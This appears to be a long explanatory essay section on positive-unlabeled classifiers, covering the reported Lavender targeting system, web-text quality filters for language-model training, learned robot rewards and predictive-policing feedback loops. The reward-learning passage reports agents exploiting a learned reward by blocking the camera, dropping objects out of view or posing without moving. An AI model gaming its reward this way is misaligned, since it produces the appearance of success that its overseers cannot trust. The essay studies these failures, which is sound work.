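One reported judgment was about the labels. Fortune (2024), summarising the +972 investigation, reported that the training data included civil defence workers, who rescue people and fight fires. Andersin reports that the definition of a "Hamas operative" changed over time, and that when it was broad, the system identified civil defence and police workers as Hamas members.

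The ratio at the start of the section shows why this would happen. Suppose 0.5 percent of residents show a pattern of calls and movements typical of civil defence workers. If 5 percent of the labelled people are civil defence workers with that pattern, the ratio is 10, so the model scores everyone with the pattern as ten times as suspicious as an average resident. If the developers removed these workers from the labels, and 0.5 percent of the remaining labelled people showed the pattern, the ratio would fall to 1, even though the software and the residents were the same.

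Human Rights Watch raises a related concern about how the law defines terrorism. In the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people for belonging to them. If a targeting tool's developers used similarly broad definitions, the model would learn to find people like the members of those organisations. It is not known whether Lavender's developers did so.

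The features are uncertain too. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. According to Human Rights Watch, the book's signs of suspicion include being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. SKYNET also used phone swapping. In war, many civilians change phones and addresses because they have lost their homes. Suppose 30 percent of known militants and 1 percent of residents changed addresses often before a war, a ratio of 30. If half of all residents then have to flee, a model trained on the earlier data will rate them as 30 times as suspicious as an average resident before the war. A developer could correct this by retraining on a crowd observed during the war, but outsiders don't know whether the military used this feature or how it dealt with displacement.

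### What an accuracy of 90 percent could mean

The reporting gives Lavender an error rate of 10 percent. If that means a tenth of the names on its list were wrong, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed had no link to an armed group. The figure is unlikely to mean that the system wrongly flagged a tenth of the civilians it scored. More than a million people lived in northern Gaza alone, and a tenth of them would be over 100,000, nearly three times the number of people on the list.

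Lavender's 10 percent figure can't be compared directly with SKYNET's 0.18 percent false alarm rate, because SKYNET's is a share of all the phones scanned, while Lavender's appears to be a share of the people flagged. If 1,000 phones in Pakistan belonged to couriers, 99.5 percent of the phones flagged at SKYNET's cutoff would belong to other people.

The reported accuracy also depends on what counts as correct. Suppose a list of 1,000 names contains 700 fighters, 200 police and civil defence workers, and 100 people with no connection to Hamas. A checker who counts the first two groups as operatives will report 90 percent accuracy, while one who counts only fighters will report 70 percent. If the training labels and the test both used the broader definition, the checker would count the model's most predictable mistakes as successes.

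The cutoff matters as well. According to Human Rights Watch, reports indicate that military officers set the score above which a person could become a target. In this invented example, a lower cutoff adds names that are less and less likely to be correct:

| Cutoff | Names on the list | Members of armed groups | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 80 | 30,000 | 19,000 | 63% |
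| 70 | 90,000 | 28,000 | 31% |

An accuracy check at a cutoff of 90 would reveal little about a list made at 70. The military would need a new check each time it moved the cutoff or changed its definition of a Hamas operative. Lowering the cutoff adds people who match the known suspects less closely, while widening the definition changes whom the model looks for. One of the sources Andersin quotes spoke of lowering the "bar" for a Hamas operative, which could mean either.

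Choosing a threshold also means deciding how much doubt an army should accept, and training data cannot settle that. The treaty Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt. Just Security notes that the US Defense Department's manual rejects this legal presumption. Noah Sylvia, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, argues that a high threshold would reduce deaths from mistaken identity and a low one could make a campaign "effectively indiscriminate".

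### The military's account

The military denies that it uses such a system to choose targets. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes its statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". The military described its software as information management tools that help analysts gather and analyse intelligence. Human Rights Watch quotes the military's description of a tool like Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Schrader (2024), in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*, reports that military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations.

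Other public statements are hard to reconcile with a complete denial. In November, months before the Lavender report, the military acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", in a statement quoted in an article preserved by the AI Incident Database. Colonel Yoav had also described a tool that located dangerous people. The denial could still be consistent with these statements if the military had stopped using the colonel's tool, or if by "identifies" it meant making a final decision without an analyst. Sylvia considers the facts in +972's report contentious and writes that outsiders can't fully judge them unless the military allows access to its systems.

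The military and the sources Andersin cites disagree most sharply about what happened after the software produced a name. The military says its rules require analysts to examine each identification independently. In a statement quoted by the NZ Herald, it added that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. That rule doesn't show how thoroughly analysts followed it. According to Andersin's sources, the review for junior militants sometimes consisted of checking that the target was a man, and one officer spent about 20 seconds on each. Checking the target's sex would remove women the system had listed by mistake, but not men.

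## Where does the same recipe shape language models and learned rewards?

Developers of language models use positive-versus-unlabeled classifiers to decide which web pages to train their models on. They choose some text they trust, train a classifier to tell it apart from unfiltered web pages, and keep the pages that score highest. Robotics researchers have used a similar classifier to reward a robot when its behavior resembles a successful demonstration.

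### The GPT-3 filter

Much of the training text for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains how the developers filtered it. They used Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText as positives, and unfiltered Common Crawl as the unlabeled crowd. *AboutMe* (2024) describes WebText as pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points from other users. A logistic regression gave each page a score s between 0 and 1 based on its words.

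The filter kept a page if a random number from a Pareto distribution was larger than 1 − s. With the developers' settings, the chance of keeping a page works out as

P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−9).

A page with a score of 1 always stayed. The chance of staying fell to 42 percent at a score of 0.9, 2.6 percent at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at 0. The developers wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also a few that were unlike the trusted text. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) reports that they discarded about 98.7 percent of pages.

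A good page entered WebText only if a Reddit user found it, posted it and got enough votes. The labelling probability e(x) was therefore much higher for a newspaper's report on an election than for an equally well-written village newsletter. A low classifier score could mean that a page was badly written or that Reddit users seldom linked to pages like it.

### Whose writing scored well

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter to find out whose writing it kept. They trained it on 240 million words of trusted text, split equally among Wikipedia, books and a public copy of WebText, and on as many words of Common Crawl. It distinguished the two with 91.7 percent accuracy on new text. They then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which they could match to census data by location.

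A regression on 968 of the schools related the average score to facts about the school and its area. The table applies the regression's coefficients to some large differences between schools, with the other factors held equal.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | 6.9 |
| 40 percentage points more adults with a degree | 2.4 |
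| Home values four times as high | 2.0 |
| Four times as many students | 1.2 |

Each effect is modest, but a school with all four advantages would score about 12 points higher. The regression explained 14 percent of the variation between schools, so most of it had other causes.

Subject matter had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

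Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other standards of good writing. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets had almost the same distribution of scores. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the correlation with the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The scores depended far more on the essay question, with answers to a question about advertisements scoring 67 points higher than answers to the baseline question. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels.

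The school newspapers are not a random sample, because all of them used the same website template. The study also didn't test which articles would train a better language model, so it can't rule out that election coverage is more useful for training than restaurant reviews. It does show that the score measured something other than accuracy or writing skill.

### Newer filters

Many developers have since changed the positives. The filter in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) takes its positives from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of artificial instructions and answers, and from popular answers on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its crowd is a random sample of English web pages that have already passed basic filters. The main version keeps the top-scoring 10 percent of pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points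 out that most of these positives are instructions or questions with answers, and few resemble an encyclopedia or a book.

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that a filter of this kind gave a zero percent chance of being high quality. Many were well written and informative, and some read like news articles. The paper attributes these scores to the many good pages in the unlabeled crowd, and to news being common there but nearly absent from the positives.

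The ranking is distorted because the positives are not a random sample of all good text. If they were, good pages in the crowd would not harm it. Suppose news makes up 10 percent of the crowd and 0.1 percent of the positives, while question-and-answer threads make up 1 percent of the crowd and 40 percent of the positives. With samples of equal size, a news page scores 0.01 and a thread scores 0.98, even if every news page is excellent.

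Text of a kind missing from both samples can get almost any score. Ostendorff (2026) ran ten filters on 3 million pages from Common Crawl in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*. The median DCLM score was 0.0005 for English websites and 0.29 for websites in other languages. This is probably because the unlabeled crowd was English, so the classifier learned to recognise ordinary English web pages but learned nothing about pages in other languages. Developers avoid this problem if they remove pages in other languages before scoring.

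Another approach is to label part of the crowd. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used set of web pages, a language model rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller model then learned to imitate the ratings. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DCLM classifier with a second classifier whose positives include pages a language model rated highly educational.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent version of this approach. The company prompted a language model to classify pages as worth keeping or not, and checked its labels against a small set of difficult pages that people had labelled. It then used the model to label several hundred thousand pages and trained a small classifier on those labels. The table shows AUC for three filters.

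| Filter | Against the judge, on ordinary web pages | Against people, on difficult pages |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Reflection AI's own | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The first column favours Reflection AI's filter because the same judge supplied its training labels. In a separate test, language models were trained on pages chosen with each filter. Models trained using DCLM's scores would have needed 1.35 times as much computing, on average, to predict general web text equally well.

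A classifier trained on both positive and negative labels no longer marks text as bad just because it differs from the trusted text, but it does learn the preferences of the judge that assigned the labels. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's filter and two similar ones from Nvidia. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's filter and by slightly more with the others. Depending on the filter, about 5 to 7 percent of pages went from a score of 2 or below to passing the usual cutoff of 3. In a second test with FineWeb-Edu's filter, the average rose in all 26 subject areas.

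Clear presentation may help make a page educational, so some increase could be justified. But when people rated 100 pages using the same instructions as FineWeb-Edu's language model, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for ordinary pages could be smaller.

### Does the filter find text like the trusted text?

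Developers often describe a filter as a way to get more text like their positives. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this belief in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*). Their crowd was a large web collection, and their sets of trusted text included OpenOrca (instructions and answers), KnowledgePile (factual pages) and ARC-Easy (a benchmark of school science questions). For each set, they trained small language models on pages chosen with increasingly strict cutoffs, always with enough pages to avoid repeating any.

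Stricter filtering generally raised the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy. But for every trusted set except ARC-Easy, the error in predicting the trusted text fell at first and then rose as filtering became stricter. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the trusted set, the strictest filters left the model worse at predicting that text than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

This happens because the score is the ratio of a page's frequency in the trusted text to its frequency in the crowd, so a page can score high by being rare in the crowd. Suppose plain explanations make up 30 percent of the trusted text and 20 percent of the web, while worked answers make up 10 percent of the trusted text and 0.1 percent of the web. The ratios are 1.5 and 100. A strict filter keeps only worked answers, even though plain explanations are three times as common in the trusted text. A model trained on the filtered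 pages will be bad at predicting plain explanations.

To check this explanation, the researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. The top part was the most similar to ARC-Easy. Strict filtering therefore helped on ARC-Easy by selecting for the part of the trusted text that resembled the benchmark.

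Nait Saada and colleagues also report that training on filtered text can beat training on the trusted text, with 53.8 percent accuracy against 50.1. OpenOrca was too small for this comparison, so they used it to select the top fifth of the web pages and treated those as the trusted set. They then trained a second filter on that set and kept the top 1 percent of pages. Because the experiment compares a strict filter with a lenient one, it is weaker evidence that filtered text can beat carefully edited text such as books.

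The classifier also learned to use length. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages, so short pages scored higher. In the copy of the GPT-3 filter, whose positives included books and encyclopedia articles, long articles scored higher. If length were a sign of quality, its effect should not reverse when the positives change.

Finally, they proposed a test of whether a score measures quality. Clean text is easier to learn from, so a model trained on a cleaner set should sometimes predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text. They checked this by shuffling the words in some documents, and models trained on less shuffled text usually did better on the more shuffled text too. Filter scores did not show this pattern. When the researchers grouped pages by score, models trained on middling pages predicted the top 5 percent better than models trained on that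 top 5 percent. The middle groups may have been more varied.

### The developers' case

A developer can reply that a filter's score need not match anyone's idea of good writing, because the filter's purpose is to produce a better language model, and filters do this. GPT-3's developers reported that filtering improved its predictions on several kinds of text from outside the training data. Despite their criticism, Nait Saada and colleagues found higher benchmark scores with most of the trusted sets, and they recommend filters for removing bad text in bulk.

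This reply also offers a way to check a filter without confirmed negatives. Nobody can check directly whether a page is "high quality", as a surveyor can check a site for a bird, but a developer can train one model on each selection of pages and compare the results. Reflection AI made this comparison its main test. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a paper on a small language model, applies the same idea to choosing the positives. It assumes that text which improves a language model will also be good for training a filter.

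The argument depends on the benchmarks used to compare the models, and benchmark performance is in effect another proxy label, this time for usefulness. Nait Saada and colleagues found that no trusted set was best on every benchmark, and that each one favoured certain tasks. If the benchmarks consist of science questions, filtering out poetry and teenagers' opinions doesn't lower the model's scores, but a user who wants help with a poem may still notice the difference.

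Stricter filtering can also stop helping. Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of web text, chosen by filters that discarded between 41 and 93 percent of pages. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. Gao also found that the share of remaining pages that resembled books stayed about level until the filter discarded roughly 60 percent of pages, then dropped sharply. Medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. The positives were pages linked from Reddit, so the strictest filters removed good text of other kinds.

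Reflection AI found a similar limit with its newer filter. It divided English web text into twenty equal groups by score and found that its smallest models did best when trained on the top three groups and its largest on the top six. For the final model, which was even larger, it kept the top nine and repeated the highest-scoring pages more often.

### A classifier that gives rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, and training makes the actions that earn a high reward more common. It is hard to write a formula that recognises from camera images whether a robot arm has lifted a toy. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, learns the reward from demonstrations instead. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell moments in the demonstrations from moments in the agent's own attempts. In the version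 described here, the agent's reward for reaching a situation s is

r(s) = −log(1 − D(s)),

where D(s) is the discriminator's estimate that s comes from a demonstration. The agent and the discriminator take turns to train.

GAIL treats every attempt by the agent as a negative. Early in training this is nearly correct, because the agent almost always fails. Later, many attempts succeed, but the discriminator is still trained to label them as negatives. Suppose the agent's successes look exactly like the demonstrations and its failures never do. If the discriminator trains on equal amounts of demonstrations and attempts, its output for a success ends up at D = 1/(1 + π), where π is the share of attempts that succeed.

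| Share of attempts that succeed | D for a success | Reward for a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.7 |

The reward for the same success shrinks as the agent improves, but success still gets a higher reward than failure, so this alone doesn't necessarily stop the agent from learning. Overfitting is a greater danger, because a discriminator with only 50 demonstrations can learn to recognise them by irrelevant details such as the lighting, and then give a low reward to everything the agent does.

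In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) proposed treating the agent's attempts as an unlabeled crowd of successes and failures. They trained the discriminator with the non-negative risk estimator of Kiryo and colleagues, using the demonstrations as labelled positives. The estimator cancels the penalty for recognising the agent's successes. In their version, the estimated loss on failures can fall slightly below zero, because small-batch estimates are noisy. Like other methods of this kind, theirs assumes that the demonstrations are representative of all successes.

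The experiments covered three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking one cube on another. The discriminators saw only camera images. All the methods learned to walk about as well as the demonstrator. On the lifting task, plain GAIL failed. GAIL with randomly altered images, a standard protection against overfitting, did better, but the new method learned faster and came close to the demonstrator. On the stacking task, the new method did much better than GAIL without fully mastering the task.

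Xu and Denil also held some lifting demonstrations out of training and checked how the discriminators classified them. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator classified fewer and fewer of them as successes, although it still recognised the demonstrations it had trained on. The new discriminator kept recognising all of them, and both discriminators correctly rejected recorded failures.

The method needs a value for π, which rises as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil used a fixed value. In the lifting task, low values led the discriminator to classify everything as a failure and high values led it to classify everything as a success, while 0.5 worked best. The cutoff for a wrong prevalence, π/(2π′), suggests why 0.5 is a reasonable choice. If we ignore the non-negative correction, setting the assumed prevalence π′ to 0.5 makes the cutoff equal to the true π, so the discriminator accepts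 any situation that is more likely to be a success than the agent's average one. By the end of training, the discriminator classified about half of the agent's attempts as successes, but the assumed π pushes it towards that share, so this isn't good evidence that half of them succeeded.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same kind of loss to learn a reward from stored attempts. It also sets π to 0.5 throughout.

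### Rewards learned from ratings

Xu and Denil applied the idea to a second kind of learned reward, in which a model learns to predict the reward from situations with known rewards, such as human ratings, and the agent trains on its predictions. These predictions can be far too high in situations unlike the rated ones. In their tests, a walking figure earned a high reward for holding a walking pose without moving. A robot arm dropped the object while its gripper was outside the camera's view, and in a stacking task it blocked the camera's view of the cubes.

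Their remedy was a discriminator that determines when to use the reward model. The rated situations are the positives and the agent's own experience is the crowd. If D(s) is above 0.5, the agent receives the predicted reward, and otherwise none. With this check, the agent learned to lift the object about as well as one trained on the true reward, and the high rewards for the tricks disappeared. A discriminator that treated all the agent's experience as negative made the opposite error, predicting rewards that were too low.

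### Sorting pages and training an agent

A text filter chooses among existing pages, whereas an agent can produce new situations until it finds one with a high score. Suppose one page in 10,000 is nonsense that gets the top score. If a filter keeps the top-scoring 10 percent of pages, all the nonsense gets through but makes up only 0.1 percent of the selected text. If it keeps the top 1 percent, nonsense makes up 1 percent. An agent that discovers an equally rare error can repeat it until the error accounts for most of its behavior.

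The difference narrows if people who write web pages respond to the filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could rewrite propaganda in the style of an encyclopedia to get it past the filter and influence a language model. They could try many versions and publish the ones that score highest, much as an agent repeats the actions that earn the most reward.

Xu and Denil's discriminator has a protection that a fixed filter lacks, because it keeps training on what the agent does. If the agent repeatedly blocks the camera, blocked views become common in the crowd while remaining absent from the positives, and their score falls. Further training can also lower the reward for a genuine success of a new kind. If an agent learns to lift the object with a grip that no demonstrator used, that grip is also common in the crowd and absent from the positives.

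## What happens when the model decides who is examined next?

When an organisation uses a model's scores to choose whom to examine, it finds positives mostly where the scores are high, and those positives become labels for the next round of training. A gap in labels that began with uneven searching can then persist or grow, even between groups that are equally likely to be positive. Each round has four steps:

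1. A classifier trained on labelled positives and an unlabeled crowd scores every case.
2. Examiners look at the cases or places with the highest scores.
3. They add the positives they find to the labelled set.
4. Everyone else stays in the crowd, whether or not anybody examined them, and the developers retrain the classifier.

When the model decides who is examined next, the labelling probability e(x) depends on the previous round's scores. Unit 8200 updated its search tools about 150 times in 2021, and those updates would have created this feedback loop if they added newly found suspects to the list.

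Suppose a city has 5,000 restaurants on its east side and 5,000 on its west side, and a tenth of those on each side break the hygiene rules every year. Inspectors can make 1,000 visits a year, and they catch every violation at the restaurants they visit. Last year they recorded 60 violations in 600 visits on the east side and 40 in 400 visits on the west side. The city's database holds only violations. The model's only feature is the side of the city, so each side's score is proportional to its number of recorded violations. The table gives the expected running totals, east first, for three ways of dividing the next visits between the two sides.

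| Visits go | Start | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the higher-scoring side | 60 / 40 | 160 / 40 | 260 / 40 | 360 / 40 |
| In proportion to the scores | 60 / 40 | 120 / 80 | 180 / 120 | 240 / 160 |
| Equally to both sides | 60 / 40 | 110 / 90 | 160 / 140 | 210 / 190 |

If all visits go to the higher-scoring side, the east ends up with nine times as many labels as the west. Splitting visits proportionally keeps the ratio at 1.5 indefinitely, while the gap grows from 20 labels to 80. Splitting them equally keeps the gap at 20 and reduces the ratio to 1.1, but the model still ranks the east first because the old records remain.

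Under the first two rules, testing the model on the violations found in each new year wouldn't expose the error, because inspectors find more violations where they make more visits.

### Selective labels

If the city also recorded visits that found nothing, the effect of uneven searching would cancel out, as it did for the clinics that stored negative results. Keeping these records takes little extra work, but if all visits are in the east, they contain no information about later changes in the west.

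Data with both outcomes for the examined cases and neither for the rest have selective labels, a problem that Lakkaraju and colleagues described in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if a judge releases that person. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as

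Y = Z · Y*,

where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if somebody observed it. With selective labels, the analyst sees both Y and Z, so a zero with Z = 1 is a confirmed negative. In positive-unlabeled data, the analyst sees only Y, so a zero could be a confirmed negative or a case that nobody examined.

Knowing Z is enough if the decision to examine depends only on the recorded features. But judges often see more than the records contain, such as whether a defendant's relatives are in court, so the people they release may be less likely to miss their trial than others with identical records.

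Most corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of being observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption, because if every judge would detain a defendant, the outcome of releasing that defendant is never observed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between judges to make up for some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 while a strict one releases 70. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are on record, and removes the 20 with the highest scores, as if the algorithm had detained them. The analyst then compares how many of the remaining 70 missed their trial with how many of the strict judge's 70 did. The method needs random assignment and can't evaluate an algorithm that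 releases more people than the most lenient judge. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* similarly relies on the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City. Correcting for the missing outcomes made its predictions more accurate.

### Drug policing in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), the best-known study of the loop, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. The police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in areas outside them. But the survey suggested similar rates of drug use across the city.

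Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. For each square of a city grid, the algorithm predicts a rate of crime at time t,

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω · exp(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the square's long-run rate and the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, which happened at times tᵢ. Each record raises the prediction by θω, and the increase then fades. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

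This result did not depend on a feedback loop, because the police records were already biased. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into the data. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not examine predictions that any police force had used. Oakland had budgeted $158,400 for PredPol but cancelled the contract, and PredPol's software did not normally forecast drug crime. Lum and Isaac replied in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that they chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure, which is harder to find for burglary or violence. Their study is good evidence that police records can misrepresent where a crime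 happens. The 20 percent figure was an assumption, so the study can't show how strong the loop would be in practice.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the loop mathematically, using an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Every day somebody draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

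If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers. An urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black balls ends with 60 percent red on average, give or take about 5 points. The true share of crime in each neighbourhood is 50 percent, but collecting more data does not pull the urn toward that figure. The restaurant example with proportional visits works the same way, except that it leaves out chance.

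If the crime rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every officer to the neighbourhood with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 and 11 percent, where the second neighbourhood ends up with all the police instead of 52 percent of them. But this can take an extremely long time. If such an urn starts with equal numbers of each colour and follows its average course, the second neighbourhood's count must grow by a factor of 31 billion to reach 90 percent of the balls.

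The urn moves much faster if old balls disappear, as old crimes do from PredPol's training data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, giving each ball a 1 percent chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 days, the simulated police allocation moved towards placing all the police in the first area, although that area had only 56.7 percent of the crime.

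Crimes that residents report enter the data wherever the officer goes, so they weaken the loop. Let a and b be the crime rates in the two neighbourhoods, and w the weight on crimes that officers discover, with the remaining weight on reported crimes. If both kinds of record follow the true rates, the long-run share of visits to the first neighbourhood, x, solves

w(b − a)x² − [w(b − a) + (1 − w)(a + b)]x + (1 − w)a = 0.

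The table gives the other neighbourhood's share, 1 − x, for rates of 10 and 11 percent.

| Weight on crimes that officers discover | Share of visits to the neighbourhood with 11 percent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 52.4% (correct) |
| 6% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 90% | 62.4% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reported crimes can't remove the error entirely. In this example, though, the error is small unless nearly all the records come from officers. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6 percent. The loop should therefore be much weaker for burglary than for drug possession, which rarely has a victim to report it.

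Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding more records from places that are visited more often. If officers go to one neighbourhood 90 percent of the time, the software drops 90 percent of the crimes they discover there and 10 percent of those in the other. For the restaurants, the city would keep 40 percent of the 60 violations in the east and 60 percent of the 40 in the west, leaving 24 on each side. Simulated urns with this correction settled near the true shares. When the researchers filtered PredPol's input in the same way, its predictions also moved around the right values, although they stayed noisy.

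This method discards 52 of the city's 100 records, and with a 90 to 10 split it would discard 82. Weighting each record by one over the chance of a visit keeps every record but, like the 1/e(x) weights, is noisy where that chance is small. An organisation that assigns visits by a fixed rule knows these chances exactly, whereas most users of positive-unlabeled data have to estimate e(x). Neither method helps if some places get no visits. Both also assume that a visit is equally likely to reveal a crime in either neighbourhood, which is false if officers search harder in one.

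### Evidence from real patrols

The main reply to Lum and Isaac was *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Mohler co-founded PredPol. The paper used data from a trial that ran for 167 to 239 days in each of three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of target areas from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report themselves.

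The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts' maps. Arrests inside the target areas were about twice as high with the algorithm's maps, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm didn't quickly change whom the police arrested. It can't detect a bias that both kinds of map shared, or one that takes years to build up. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say pessimism may be justified if a system forecasts arrests or crimes that depend on officers' discretion.

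Patrols can also prevent crime, which reverses the feedback loop by lowering a square's later scores. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied a US jurisdiction of more than a million people that changed the list of crimes behind its PredPol maps in November 2019. The software kept generating the old maps, so Jabri could compare target squares officers had received with similar ones they never saw. Sending officers to a square reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, or roughly 30 percent.

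Reports of gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 squares, perhaps because officers heard shots or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. Both kinds of incident fed PredPol's predictions, so the rise in gunshot reports strengthened the loop, while the change in the other kind weakened it. There was weaker evidence that traffic incidents also rose, as one would expect, since officers have to be present to notice them.

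Older methods of choosing patrol areas have feedback loops too. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight combinations of crime type, police numbers and reporting. They compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crimes are densest. On average, PredPol spread police more fairly and detected more crime. But the distribution of police across neighbourhoods became more uneven over time in all eight combinations with PredPol, compared with six with maps based on the past month and three with maps based on a longer history.

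The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were in the data. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol moved police towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes it usually moved them towards white neighbourhoods. The simulation assumed that the city's database was complete, that every neighbourhood reported crime at the same rate and that patrols did not prevent crime. It therefore shows how the methods respond to the same records, but not how far police patrols in Baltimore would shift.

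People can create the same loop without software. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, a preliminary draft by González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment with 182 captains of Colombia's national police. The captains saw the number of crime reports from two imaginary neighbourhoods, could look up the share of crimes that residents reported, and had to say which neighbourhood had more crime. For example, a neighbourhood with 120 reports and a 75 percent reporting rate has 160 crimes, while one with 100 reports and a 50 percent rate has 200. The captains were right 77 percent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41 percent of the time when it didn't.

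One group of neighbourhoods started with higher reporting rates, and each prediction raised future reporting in the chosen area. Under these conditions, 37 percent of the captains kept overpredicting crime in the same places. Advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting did not improve the average prediction, and the captains who ignored reporting rates tended to reject the advice. A police force that pays for a corrected model may therefore also have to train the people who use it.

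### What random checks buy

Suppose the city reserves 200 of its 1,000 yearly visits for restaurants chosen at random and keeps the results separate. Inspectors would find about 10 violations on each side a year, or about 30 on each side after three years. Chance could easily make the totals 35 and 25, but the old imbalance would not affect them. If the city instead added these results to the old database and sent the other 800 visits to the higher-scoring side, the totals after three years would be 330 and 70.

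In this city, random visits find as many violations as targeted ones, because restaurants in the east are no worse than the others. But if the model were good enough to pick restaurants with a 30 percent chance of a violation, 200 targeted visits would find 60 violations, and 200 random ones would find only 20. The city would miss 40 violations a year in exchange for knowing whether its model still worked. When the examination is a police search, random checks also burden people the police have no reason to suspect.

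### Choosing the most informative checks

Active learning reduces the number of checks by choosing the cases that would teach the model most. Suppose a bird lives in every wood above a certain level of forest cover and in none below it. Finding that level to within one percentage point takes on the order of 100 visits to random woods, while a surveyor who always visits the wood in the middle of the remaining range needs about seven. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses a threshold of this kind as its standard example.

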